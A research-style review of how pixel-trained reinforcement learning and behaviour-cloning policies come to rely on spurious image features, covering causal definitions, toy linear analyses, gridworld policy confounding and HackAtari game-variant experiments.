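# Spurious features in deep reinforcement learning from pixels, and whether human-guided augmentation reduces reliance on them

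## What does it mean for a policy trained from pixels to rely on a spurious feature?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and it is said to learn from pixels when its only input is images, such as a game screen or the view from a robot's camera. Nobody tells the network which parts of the image matter, so training can produce a rule that scores well but depends on something unrelated to the task, such as a scoreboard or the colour of the floor. When that part of the image changes, the score can fall sharply. Depending on their field, researchers call this shortcut learning, observational overfitting or causal confusion. It remains a problem in robotics. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting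 Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) lists camera viewpoint, background and lighting among the incidental factors that robot policies may use because they correlate with successful actions in the training data.

### From a screen to an action

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set up the loop that later work on games builds on. At each time step $t$ the agent picks one action from a fixed list, the game emulator advances, and the agent gets back a new image and a reward $r_t$, here the change in the game score. The aim is a high return,

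$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t}\, r_{t'},$$

which adds up all rewards from now until the game ends at step $T$ and shrinks each one by a factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. The policy, written $\pi$, is the function that maps what the agent receives to an action. What it receives at one step, an image or a short stack of images, is the observation. The game software also keeps a state (positions, speeds, the score), but the agent never gets direct access to it.

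The 2013 network takes the last four frames as input, since a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Each frame is shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, which makes 28,224 numbers in total. The first convolutional layer slides small filters over the frames. Each filter is a grid of learned weights that gives a large output wherever the patch under it resembles a certain pattern. The second layer does the same to the first layer's output, so its filters cover larger patches of the screen. A third layer combines the results from all positions, and the last layer has one output per action. Mnih and colleagues used 16 filters in the first layer, 32 in the second and 256 units in the third. Their larger 2015 version, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes, has three convolutional layers of 32, 64 and 64 filters, followed by 512 combining units. The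 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents that design as its Atari network.

Each output is a Q-value, an estimate of the return if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent takes the action with the largest Q-value, apart from some random moves to explore. Training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the next step. In other methods, the network outputs action probabilities. The softmax function, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives as $\exp(z_i)/\sum_j \exp(z_j)$, converts the last layer's numbers $z_i$ into these probabilities. For example, outputs of 2, 1 and 0 for "up", "down" and "stay" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

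Much of the evidence about human guidance comes from a different training method, behaviour cloning, which does without reward. An expert plays or drives, a recorder stores $N$ pairs of observation $o_i$ and action $a_i$, and training minimises the average prediction error

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\pi(o_i), a_i),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the policy's output is from what the expert did. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it has a weakness of its own. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a cloned driving policy whose camera view includes the dashboard. A light there comes on whenever the driver brakes, so "brake when the light is on" predicts the recorded actions very well and is useless on the road. They then produced the effect in Atari games by printing the previous action on the screen.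 In Pong the policy that received the printed action had a lower error on held-out demonstrations than the policy without it, and earned less reward when it actually played.

A reinforcement learning agent would have trouble settling on the brake-light rule, because it would have to act on the rule while still learning. It would never start braking, so it would crash and its reward would fall. The dependencies that survive reinforcement learning are therefore mostly ones that go with a high score in the training environment, which makes them harder to notice, so results about cloned policies may not apply to agents trained this way.

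### Irrelevant, spurious, relied upon

A task-irrelevant feature is a part or property of the image that could change without changing which action is best. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the floor colour and background style of a simulated robot scene as examples. It models each observation as an image rendered from the state and a list of such context settings.

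Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, use a slightly different split that brings out where the trouble starts. They write the observation in level $\theta$ of a game as

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)),$$

where $f(s)$ is the part that carries over to every level (the character, the monsters, the items), $g_\theta(s)$ is decoration that differs from level to level, and $h$ combines the two into one picture. The decoration is a function of the state $s$ too. In the side-scrolling game Sonic the Hedgehog the clouds slide backwards as the character runs forwards, so the clouds carry information about progress. That correlation is what makes a task-irrelevant feature spurious: during training it goes along with good actions or with reward. A wall colour that the software draws at random for every game, independently of everything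 else, is irrelevant without being spurious.

Both terms describe the images and the task, while reliance describes the policy. It is the degree to which changing a feature, with all else fixed, changes the policy's actions or its score. These two measures can differ, because a few changed actions may not lower the score. A changed pixel may also shift every Q-value without affecting the agent's play, if the same action still has the largest Q-value.

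For example, a frame of Pong contains a ball, the agent's green paddle, the opponent's brown paddle and the score digits. The digits do not affect where the ball will arrive. If an experimenter changes the digits and the policy's output stays the same, they are both irrelevant and unused, so they are not a concern.

In Pong, the game's program moves the opponent's paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above, so the paddle's height roughly matches the ball's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reported that trained agents use the opponent's position to work out where to meet the ball, a misalignment that was previously unknown. This reliance does no harm while the opponent keeps to its program. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even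 close to Human Intelligence*, removed the correlation by overwriting one value in the game's memory, which made the opponent stand still whenever the ball travels towards the agent. The ball moves as it did before, and so should the agent's green paddle, yet they report that performance drops. The policy itself has not changed, so whether its reliance on the opponent's paddle does harm depends on the images it receives.

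The opponent's paddle can be relevant in Pong, since a good player might aim away from it, but it is irrelevant to the narrower question of where the ball will cross the agent's side. Quite a few disputed cases seem to be similar, and classifying them requires specifying which decision the feature is supposed to be irrelevant to.

### Setting a feature instead of watching it

It is hard to tell from a log of a thousand ordinary Pong games whether the agent's moves depend on the ball or the opponent, because the two move together. Telling them apart requires moving one while keeping the other fixed.

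In causal theory, the do-operator distinguishes setting a variable, regardless of what normally determines it, from observing its value. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, explain it with visits to the doctor. Illness is common among people who visit a doctor, so $P(\text{ill} \mid \text{visit})$ is high. If we instead sent people to the doctor regardless of how they felt, the probability of illness would be $P(\text{ill} \mid do(\text{visit}))$, which is the ordinary rate of illness because the visit does not make anyone ill.

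Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, a method that brings human gaze into behaviour cloning, use the operator to define robustness. Let $u$ stand for the factors that an optimal agent needs for its decision and $v$ for all the others. A policy is robust if

$$P(\pi(o) \mid do(u, v)) = P(\pi(o) \mid do(u, v'))$$

for every $u$, $v$ and $v'$. That is, hold the relevant factors fixed, set the others to any new values, and the probabilities of the actions stay the same. In Pong this means keeping the ball and the green paddle where they are and putting the brown paddle anywhere at all.

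The $do$ matters here. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) states the same ideal without it, as $P(a \mid u, v) = P(a \mid u)$, which means that given the relevant feature $u$, the shortcut feature $v$ makes no further difference to the action. This is nearly equivalent if the policy must satisfy it at every combination of $u$ and $v$, but it is a weak check on training data. If the opponent's height followed exactly from the ball's movements, each $u$ would occur with only one $v$, and the equation would hold even for a policy that used only the opponent's paddle.

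A reinforcement learning agent can correctly predict the reward from an action and still rely on a spurious feature. Schulte and Poupart's main argument is that an agent learning from its own experience knows the causes of its own actions, so no hidden factor can cause both the action and the reward, and the conditional probabilities it learns are already causal. This seems right, but the $do$ in their result applies to the action, as in $P(\text{reward} \mid do(\text{action}), \text{state})$, while the $do$ in the definition of robustness applies to the contents of the picture. An agent can be correct that moving up now will earn a point and still be using the opponent's paddle to decide when to move.

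A policy can be robust without being competent. Banayeeanzade and colleagues point out that a policy that always gives the same action satisfies their definition of robustness. That definition is all-or-nothing, but reliance comes in degrees, so in practice experimenters vary a feature and report how much the actions or the score change.

### What the generalisation gap measures, and two ways for images to change

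The usual yardstick for failure in new surroundings is the generalisation gap, the policy's average return in its training environments minus its average return in unseen ones:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \text{train}) - R(\pi, \text{test}).$$

In Procgen, a suite of games with procedurally generated levels, the standard protocol is to train on 200 fixed levels and test on the full range. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recommends using the gap between training and test scores alongside test performance, not instead of it, because a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero. If one policy scores 900 in training and 600 in testing, and another scores 500 and 450, the second has a much smaller gap, but most people would still prefer the first.

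The gap also doesn't measure reliance on spurious features. A policy that never used one can still fail on a new maze layout, and an agent that depends heavily on the opponent's paddle shows no gap if it is tested on more of the same Pong. The gap can indicate whether a policy relies on spurious features only when the test involves a visual shift, which changes the images but not the task, and even then the kind of shift matters a lot.

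*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of distribution shift. Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions, $z$ a feature value and $y$ the correct answer. Diversity shift comes from values of $z$ that occur only in training or only at test, such as a background that the training images never contained. Correlation shift comes from values that occur in both but whose link to $y$ has changed, so that $p(y \mid z) \neq q(y \mid z)$. The paper's example of correlation shift is a set of handwritten digits in red or green ink, where colour predicts the label in training and the link flips at test. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) calls this distinction a particularly useful taxonomy.

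If the best action in Pong is treated as the correct answer, a purple background is a diversity shift. The frozen opponent is mainly a correlation shift, because the brown paddle can stand at the same heights as before but its position no longer depends on the ball's. A motionless paddle beside a moving ball may also be new to the policy, as real shifts are rarely purely of one kind. Learning to cope with every background colour won't necessarily help a policy cope with the frozen opponent. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared methods for coping with shifted data on both types of dataset, with most methods beating plain training on at most one type. Even on the four datasets where diversity shift dominates, the best average accuracy was 71.1 per cent, against 70.5 for plain training. These results come from image classification, so they are a reason to test policies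 on both kinds of shift but don't prove that reinforcement learning behaves the same way.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) tests a broken correlation more cleanly, using robots that follow a verbal instruction. The training data always pair task A with visual cue A and task B with visual cue B, and the test swaps the cues. The paper also counts how often the robot attempts the task paired with the cue in training instead of the one in the instruction. A success rate alone would not distinguish this error from failures that show no reliance on the cue, such as dropping the object.

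Research on these problems often uses saliency maps and human masks. A saliency map scores each pixel by its estimated influence on the policy's output. These maps can mislead. For example, Blüml and colleagues note that maps for Pong agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests sensible play. A human mask shows the regions that a person marked, or looked at, as relevant to the decision.

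Augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images, can serve different purposes. Ma and colleagues credit random cropping, which treats every frame alike, with better sample efficiency, meaning that the agent needs less experience to reach a given score in training. They add that transformations mild enough to leave the best action unchanged do not supply enough variety to improve generalisation. Faster learning is therefore not evidence that an agent relies less on spurious features. Human-guided augmentation alters only what lies outside the region a person has marked, which should weaken any correlation between the scenery and the right action. It does not address spurious features inside that region, and a person watching Pong may well mark the opponent's paddle.

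## Why do agents come to depend on image features that do not matter for the task?

An agent can come to depend on the scenery only if the scenery predicts the right action during training. This can happen because the agent sees too few levels, because its own behavior creates the link, or because an expert's recordings contain it. More data removes some of these links but not others. While the link holds, a policy that uses the scenery can score exactly as well as one that ignores it, in which case the reward doesn't favor either. Which policy training produces then depends on things like the network's starting weights and how strongly each feature shows up in the pixels.

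### One task shown through many images

Song and colleagues gave the problem with small sets of levels the name observational overfitting. In their set-up the states, actions, rewards and rules of movement are the same in every level. Only the observation function $\phi_\theta$ changes, which joins the shared content $f(s)$ to the level's own decoration $g_\theta(s)$. Training draws $m$ levels at random and maximises the average return on them,

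$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_{\theta_i}(\pi),$$

although the real aim is a high average over every level that the generator could produce. A policy whose actions did not depend on the decoration would earn the same return in all of them and have no generalisation gap. So in this set-up, unlike in most games, a gap can only come from reliance on the decoration.

The decoration also has to track the agent's progress. Song and colleagues contrast this with earlier benchmarks, in which the background changed with little or no relation to progress. Such a background may distract an agent, but the agent can't learn a working rule from it.

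Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, accept most of this account but disagree about how many decision processes are involved. Song and colleagues treat each level as a separate Markov decision process, the formal description of a task by its states, actions, transitions and rewards. Bertoin and Rachelson argue that there is only one such process, because the underlying rules never change and each level just shows a different part of it. They see the failure as ordinary overfitting to a small sample, as in supervised learning. This disagreement does not affect the algebra below.

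### An image made of two numbers

Suppose that the state is a single number $s$, that the right output is also $s$, and that the "image" has two entries. The object contributes $s$ and the background contributes $3s$. A linear policy with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ outputs

$$w_1 \cdot s + w_2 \cdot 3s = (w_1 + 3w_2)\,s,$$

so any weights with $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$ are right on every training image. The pair $(1, 0)$ ignores the background, and $(0, 1/3)$ uses nothing else.

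Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to the entry it multiplies, so $w_2$ always moves three times as far as $w_1$. With $s = 1$, a step size of 0.05 and half the squared error as the loss, the first step from $(0, 0)$ leads to $(0.05, 0.15)$, which gives an output of 0.5. The second leads to $(0.075, 0.225)$ and an output of 0.75. The error halves at every step, and the weights converge to $(0.1, 0.3)$.

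The policy is now perfect on the training images, and 90 per cent of its output comes from the background, since $0.3 \times 3s = 0.9s$. If the background goes to zero, the output falls to $0.1s$. If the background changes sign, the output is $-0.8s$, which has the wrong sign.

The background got the larger share here only because its signal was stronger. If the background is $c$ times as strong as the object, the same calculation gives it a share of $c^2/(1+c^2)$, which is half at $c = 1$ and 10 per cent at $c = 1/3$. In a game where the ball takes up a few pixels and scenery fills the rest of the screen, $c$ could be large, but a real network is not linear and its filters may pick out small objects quite well.

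The starting weights also affect how much the policy relies on the background. If training starts from $(0.3, -0.1)$, the two contributions cancel on every training image, so the error is the same as from zero. Gradient descent therefore adds the same $(0.1, 0.3)$ and stops at $(0.4, 0.2)$, which would still give $0.4s$ without the background. Starting from $(-0.3, 0.1)$ leads to $(-0.2, 0.4)$, which gives the wrong sign when the background is removed. All these policies have zero training error, so we cannot distinguish them by their training scores.

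A second level in which the background is $-3s$ would determine the weights uniquely, because only $(1, 0)$ satisfies both $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$ and $w_1 - 3w_2 = 1$.

### How many levels it takes

Two levels are enough there because the background is a single number. Song and colleagues worked out a case with $n$ numbers in the state and $p$ in the background, where $p$ is much larger than $n$. The observation and the action are

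$$o = \begin{bmatrix} W_c \\ W_\theta \end{bmatrix} s, \qquad a = K o.$$

The matrix $W_c$ is the same in all levels, and the software draws a new $W_\theta$ for each level. Both matrices preserve lengths, so the shared content and the decoration each carry full information about the state, at equal strength. The task is a one-step version of the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. The environment adds the action to the state $s$, and the cost is half the squared length of the result, so the best action is $-s$.

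With one level, the policy can take any fraction $\alpha$ of its output from the shared content and $1 - \alpha$ from the decoration, and perform equally well in training. Gradient descent from zero weights converges to the solution with the smallest weights overall. For $m$ levels whose decorations are at right angles to one another, that solution takes $1/(m+1)$ of its output from the decoration and the rest from the shared content. The decoration's share is therefore a half with one level, 10 per cent with nine and 1 per cent with 99. If the decoration is three times as strong, as in the two-number image, its share becomes $9/(9+m)$, which falls to 10 per cent only at 81 levels.

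On a new level the decoration contributes nothing on average, so the action comes out too small. The expected cost there, for a policy that started from zero weights, simplifies to

$$\frac{n}{2(m+1)^2}\left(1 + \frac{nm}{p}\right).$$

Random starting weights with standard deviation $\psi$ add a second term,

$$\frac{n^2\psi^2}{2(m+1)}\left(m + 2 - \frac{n m^2}{p}\right),$$

because the training images never correct weights in directions that those images do not contain. With $n = 10$, $p = 1000$, $m = 10$ and $\psi = 1$, the first term is about 0.045 and the second is 50, while a policy that does nothing at all has a cost of 5. Starting weights that large are unusual, and $\psi = 0.01$ would bring the 50 down to 0.005. But the second term also falls much more slowly as levels accumulate. Going from 10 levels to 50 only cuts it roughly in half.

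The one-step formula only partly carries over to longer tasks. In the full regulator problem, with 100 shared numbers and 1,000 decorative ones by default, Song and colleagues found that the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of decorative entries, which the formula does not predict. Adding linear layers also narrowed the gap. A stack of linear layers can express only what a single linear layer can, so the improvement must come from how gradient descent moves through the possible solutions.

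The choice of network had a similar effect in a 2019 test that showed convolutional networks only the decoration, so that a high score required memorising each level. The Atari network could memorise 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA, a network with residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output), could memorise two but not five, and a larger version of IMPALA could not memorise two. The network with the most parameters memorised the least, so excess capacity doesn't explain the problem, at least in this test.

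### Correlations that the agent creates itself

The link between decoration and progress can come from the levels, as described above, but an agent can also create one by always doing the same thing. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits* and demonstrate it in small gridworlds, where the agent receives its position and a few other variables instead of pixels.

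The main example is a T-shaped maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must then walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is +1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The signal is visible only in the first cell, but the policy receives a stack of past observations, so it can still use the signal later.

Early in training, the agent wanders and needs the signal to know which goal is right. Once it finds the shortest routes, it moves up to the upper path after a green signal and down to the lower path after a purple one. From the second step onwards, its location reveals which signal it received, so a policy that uses only the location at that point performs just as well.

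The do-operator shows what has gone wrong. When the trained agent arrives at the green goal by its usual route, the reward is always +1. If an experimenter puts it there regardless of the signal, the reward is +1 or −1. In general, let $\Phi(s)$ stand for the variables that the policy still uses. The policy confounds them if, for some state and action,

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^\pi(do(\Phi(s)), a),$$

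or if the same mismatch appears in the predictions of the next step.

To test this, Suau and colleagues put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower paths. Both paths are possible in the original maze, so the ice only forces the agent onto a route it no longer takes. They compared two training methods over ten runs each. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns only from games the current policy has just played. DQN, the Q-value method from the Atari work, also learns from a replay buffer of older experience.

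PPO's return in the icy maze rose at first and then fell as the agent settled on its two paths. DQN stayed optimal with and without ice, apparently because its replay buffer held older experience. When Suau and colleagues cut the buffer from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, DQN's return on the ice fell too. Keeping 10 per cent of actions random until the end of training prevented this drop even with the small buffer.

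They also tested directly whether the policy had stopped using the signal. They fed the network the same stack of observations twice, once with the signal's colour swapped, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap made a large difference in the top right cell, just before the goal. By 100,000 steps, it mattered only in the first cell. Training had therefore removed a dependence that the policy had already acquired and would need again.

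Overriding 20 per cent of PPO's actions with random ones stopped the decline in the T-maze, but it did not help in a second gridworld, where the agent has to collect a key at the start of a corridor and open a door at the end. In training, the agent always has the key by the time it gets near the door. In the test, it starts near the door without the key and behaves as if it had it. Occasional random steps probably do too little to break the correlation between being near the door and having the key.

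In both mazes the agent's location matters for the task, and the fault is that the policy drops other information it needs. Suau and colleagues also give an example of a feature that is useless in itself, based on the timer in Sonic, one of the features that saliency maps highlighted in Song and colleagues' agents. If every game starts in the same place and the agent always makes the same moves, the time step alone determines where the agent is, so a policy could choose each move from the time step. Suau and colleagues use this example to prove that a policy's representation can contain a variable with no bearing on the task, but they report no training run for it. Their experiments therefore support the general mechanism better than the claim that it makes pixel-trained agents pick up scenery, and they don't establish how much it does so in realistic settings.

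### Copying an expert

Behaviour cloning has no such feedback between the policy and its training data, because the expert's demonstrations are recorded before training starts. The correlation comes from the expert's behaviour. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up to the gridworld work, therefore uses the term "policy confounding" only for agents that help create the correlation.

In the brake-light example from de Haan and colleagues, the light predicts braking very well because each braking episode lasts many frames. If a driver brakes once every 200 frames and holds the pedal for 20, the rule "brake when the light is on" fails only on the frame where braking begins and the first frame after it ends, so it is right 99 per cent of the time.

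More careful validation on recorded data does not expose the policy's reliance on the brake light. In de Haan and colleagues' causal diagram, the previous observation and the previous action influence everything in the current image, including the light. The expert's next action depends on only some of the image, such as a pedestrian in the road. The expert is still driving in held-out recordings, so the light and the next action are correlated as they were in training. That correlation breaks only when the cloned policy drives, because the previous action is then the policy's rather than the expert's.

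Adding demonstrations does not reliably fix the problem either. De Haan and colleagues trained policies with and without the previous action in the input, using datasets of different sizes, on Pong and two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper. Policies without the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies with it needed many more demonstrations to get there or never did.

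The extra information can also arise naturally. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a 2019 driving study in the game GTA-V, in which one policy received the car's past positions and an otherwise identical one did not. The policy with the history predicted the expert's actions better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But when driving, it covered a shorter distance (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the collision counts varied a lot.

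A small amount of the policy's own experience can reveal the mistake. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets, and kept the subset that earned the most reward. On MountainCar and Hopper, this method found the true causes of the expert's actions within tens of episodes.

Other papers call the same problem the copycat problem, or latching, including *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025). These names fit cases in which a policy copies a past action. Cloned policies can also pick up a correlation from the way a demonstrator arranged the scene. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may use the bowl to locate the cup, and it will grasp the cup successfully in every training scene.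 *CIVIL* also analyses this as a linear regression, and the bowl plays the same part as the background in the two-number image.

*CUPID* (2025) shows how much relying on an irrelevant feature can hurt a policy's performance on a real robot arm. The robot had to take a book from a stack, pulling it out horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. In the demonstrations, a white background was associated with the horizontal pull. In tests against a white background, the cloned policy succeeded only 44 per cent of the time, and it often pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall. After the researchers filtered out the demonstrations that had led to this behaviour, the success rate was 84 per cent. The type of error is more informative than the rate, because a policy that relied on the background would tend to pull horizontally when it was white.

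### When more data removes the dependence

*Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) expresses a spurious correlation as positive mutual information between the actions $a$ and the task-irrelevant factors $v$ in the training data, $I_{\text{train}}(a, v) > 0$, so knowing $v$ helps predict $a$. This condition covers all the cases above, but it doesn't show whether the correlation would persist in a larger dataset.

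Observational overfitting occurs only when an agent trains on a small number of levels. As the number of levels with independent decoration grows, the decoration's contribution to the output shrinks towards zero, except for any effect left over from the initial weights. Policy confounding can occur in a single maze, and longer training made it worse because the extra data came from the same narrow set of paths. Giving the agent experience of other routes helps to reduce this confounding.

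For a cloned policy, the answer depends on whether the images show the expert's reasons for acting. If the road ahead explains every action, the brake light adds no information once the policy has learned to read the road, and with enough recordings a flexible network can learn the correct action even in frames where the light is misleading. But if the driver brakes for a siren, which the camera doesn't record, the light carries information found nowhere else in the image, and collecting more hours of driving won't change that. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that when the expert has information the learner lacks, methods that train only on the expert's recordings come to rely on the confounded features, while sequence models that train on the learner's own behaviour can recover the expert's behaviour in the limit.

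The correlation can also come from the training environment itself. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, give the example of a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic by night. Brightness and traffic both vary with human activity, which the car does not observe, but brightness does not cause traffic. More driving in the same city confirms the pattern, but it fails when a big event brings heavy traffic at night.

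A reinforcement learning agent can experiment only with what its actions control, so it can still come to depend on irrelevant features. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) tested this with a state of two numbers, $X$ and $Z$, where $Z$ is correlated with the reward but has no effect on it, and the agent cannot change $Z$ independently of $X$. Agents trained with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning method, soon reached high reward, but they did worse once the experimenters set $Z$ by hand. More training in the original environment would not have helped, because none of the agent's actions could separate the two numbers.

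Most real correlations are imperfect, and then the amount of data matters more gradually. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the data, which includes both the rule and the corrections for its mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is right 90 per cent of the time, while the true rule takes 100 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the true rule gives the shorter total description after roughly 190 examples. If the shortcut is right 99 per cent of the time, like the brake light, this takes about 1,100 examples. If the shortcut is never wrong, it gives the shorter description however much data there is.

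This is consistent with de Haan and colleagues' finding that extra demonstrations improved their policies slowly or not at all. The theory also implies that if the unreliable cue is the complicated one, a model will ignore it when data are scarce and start to use it as the dataset grows. Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks followed the predicted sequence on a partly synthetic benchmark. However, they studied supervised learning, and an agent whose data change with its policy may not go through the same stages.

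There is some evidence that imperfect correlations matter less in reinforcement learning as well, so the claim in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that standard agents exploit any feature correlated with reward looks too strong. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained language agents with reinforcement learning to decide when to call a tool. The prompts contained planted superficial cues that were correlated with needing the tool. The agents came to depend on the cues when the correlation was strong, but the effect largely disappeared below about 80 per cent. The inputs were text, so the threshold may be quite different for pixels. The study also suggests that agents may become more prone to the shortcut as they get better at using the tool. An additional reward for calling the tool only when the task required it removed the dependence without lowering performance.

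## Which irrelevant features have trained agents been shown to use?

Researchers have found trained agents using the colour of objects, the height of an opponent's paddle, the usual location of a goal and the viewpoint of a camera. In each test, they changed something in the environment without retraining the policy, then measured the policy's score or actions. Many of these tests use Atari games, where the results need careful interpretation because changing a game can also change how a good player should act.

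### Editing a game through its memory

Researchers cannot rewrite the rules of Atari games directly because the code is proprietary, so *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) overwrites the console's working memory while a game runs. This memory consists of numbered cells that hold values such as positions and colours. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. The right cell can be hard to find. Pong, for example, stores the height of the opponent's paddle in cells 21 and 50, but it overwrites cell 50 at every step, so only changing cell 21 has an effect.

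The first release had 50 variants of 16 games. By 2025 the collection had grown to more than 224 variants of more than 33 games, and Blüml and colleagues used 32 of the variants, covering 17 games, to compare agents with people. They tested six kinds of agent that learn from pixels: DQN, three of its descendants (C51, i-DQN and MDQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which combines a distributed training method with its own larger network. All had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames.

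Most of these variants are meant to be simplifications. If a game becomes harder, a lower score may only reflect the difficulty, which was a weakness of earlier tests. A variant that people find no harder removes that explanation. The measure is the change in score relative to random play,

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{var}} - R_{\text{var}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|},$$

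where $M$ is the player's score and $R$ the score of a player that acts at random. Zero means no change, and −100 per cent means that the player has dropped to the level of random play.

Every kind of agent did worse on the variants overall. IMPALA held up best among the pixel agents. Its average score on the variants stayed above expert human level, but it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games in the human comparison. The table gives some of the scores that Blüml and colleagues report, with the original game before the arrow and the variant after it.

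| Variant | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Boxing, player's figure red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Star Gunner, mountains removed | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
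| Kangaroo, enemies removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

The human scores come from an online study of 160 people, of whom 128 were included in the analysis; the rest had technical trouble or gave up. Each person practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and finally the variant for 15 minutes. Scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly on BankHeist and fell clearly on MsPacman.

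The test for people differed somewhat from the one for agents. People could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variant, whereas the agents' weights were frozen. People also always played the variant last, so they had more practice by then but may have been more tired. Blüml and colleagues offer fatigue as one explanation for the MsPacman results.

The participants were also not very good at some of the games. In Boxing they did no better than random play in either version. In Pong with the frozen opponent they scored −12.2 and DQN scored −15, even though their score had improved by 55 per cent on the measure above and DQN's had fallen by 86 per cent. With only eight or nine people per game, the ranges for the two versions of Pong overlap heavily. The study gives decent evidence that most variants are no harder for a person, but weaker evidence about how well a skilled person's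 habits would transfer, because few participants had time to become skilled.

### When a lower score shows reliance

An easier game can still require different actions. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who can punch monkeys, collect fruit and climb to her joey. A policy that earns its points by punching monkeys scores zero once they are removed. This shows that it never learned to reach the joey, but it isn't reliance on an irrelevant feature, because the monkeys were a real source of reward. Stopping the cars in Freeway changes when the chicken should move, and a new maze in MsPacman changes where to go. One River Raid variant restricts shooting and lets the player collect points by dodging enemies instead.

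In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the variants themselves, which helps show whether a variant is harder to learn than the original game. An agent trained on the original MsPacman scored 2,312 in that game and 456 in a different maze. An agent trained in the different maze scored 2,228 there, so that maze was no harder to learn. But PPO agents scored zero on Kangaroo without enemies and Donkey Kong without barrels even when trained on those variants. Removing the danger had made these games easier for people but apparently impossible for PPO to learn, perhaps because the agent no longer came across any reward early on. For these two variants, a zero from an agent trained on the original is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

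Training an agent on a modified game can show that the variant is learnable, but not that the changed feature is irrelevant to the task. When Delfosse and colleagues disabled one of the boxer's arms in Boxing, PPO's score fell from 91 to 2, while an agent trained with one arm reached 82. The missing arm is relevant to the task, and the people in their small study also did worse without it.

Colour changes, which a person would hardly mind, look like a cleaner test because the rules stay the same. Making the player's figure red in Boxing cut the scores of DQN, PPO and IMPALA from above 90 to about the level of random play. In River Raid, changing the colours cut PPO's score from 16,186 to 368, well below the 1,476 that random play earned.

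The PPO agents, however, receive the game in greyscale, as Atari agents usually do, so a new colour reaches them as a new brightness. Under the usual conversion, pure red and a medium green (130 out of 255) both become a grey of about 76. A red figure on a green floor that a person sees easily can therefore be almost invisible to the agent. If that happened, the low score would show that the agent needs to see its own figure, which is not a fault. Testing the same variant with a colour of clearly different brightness would separate the two explanations.

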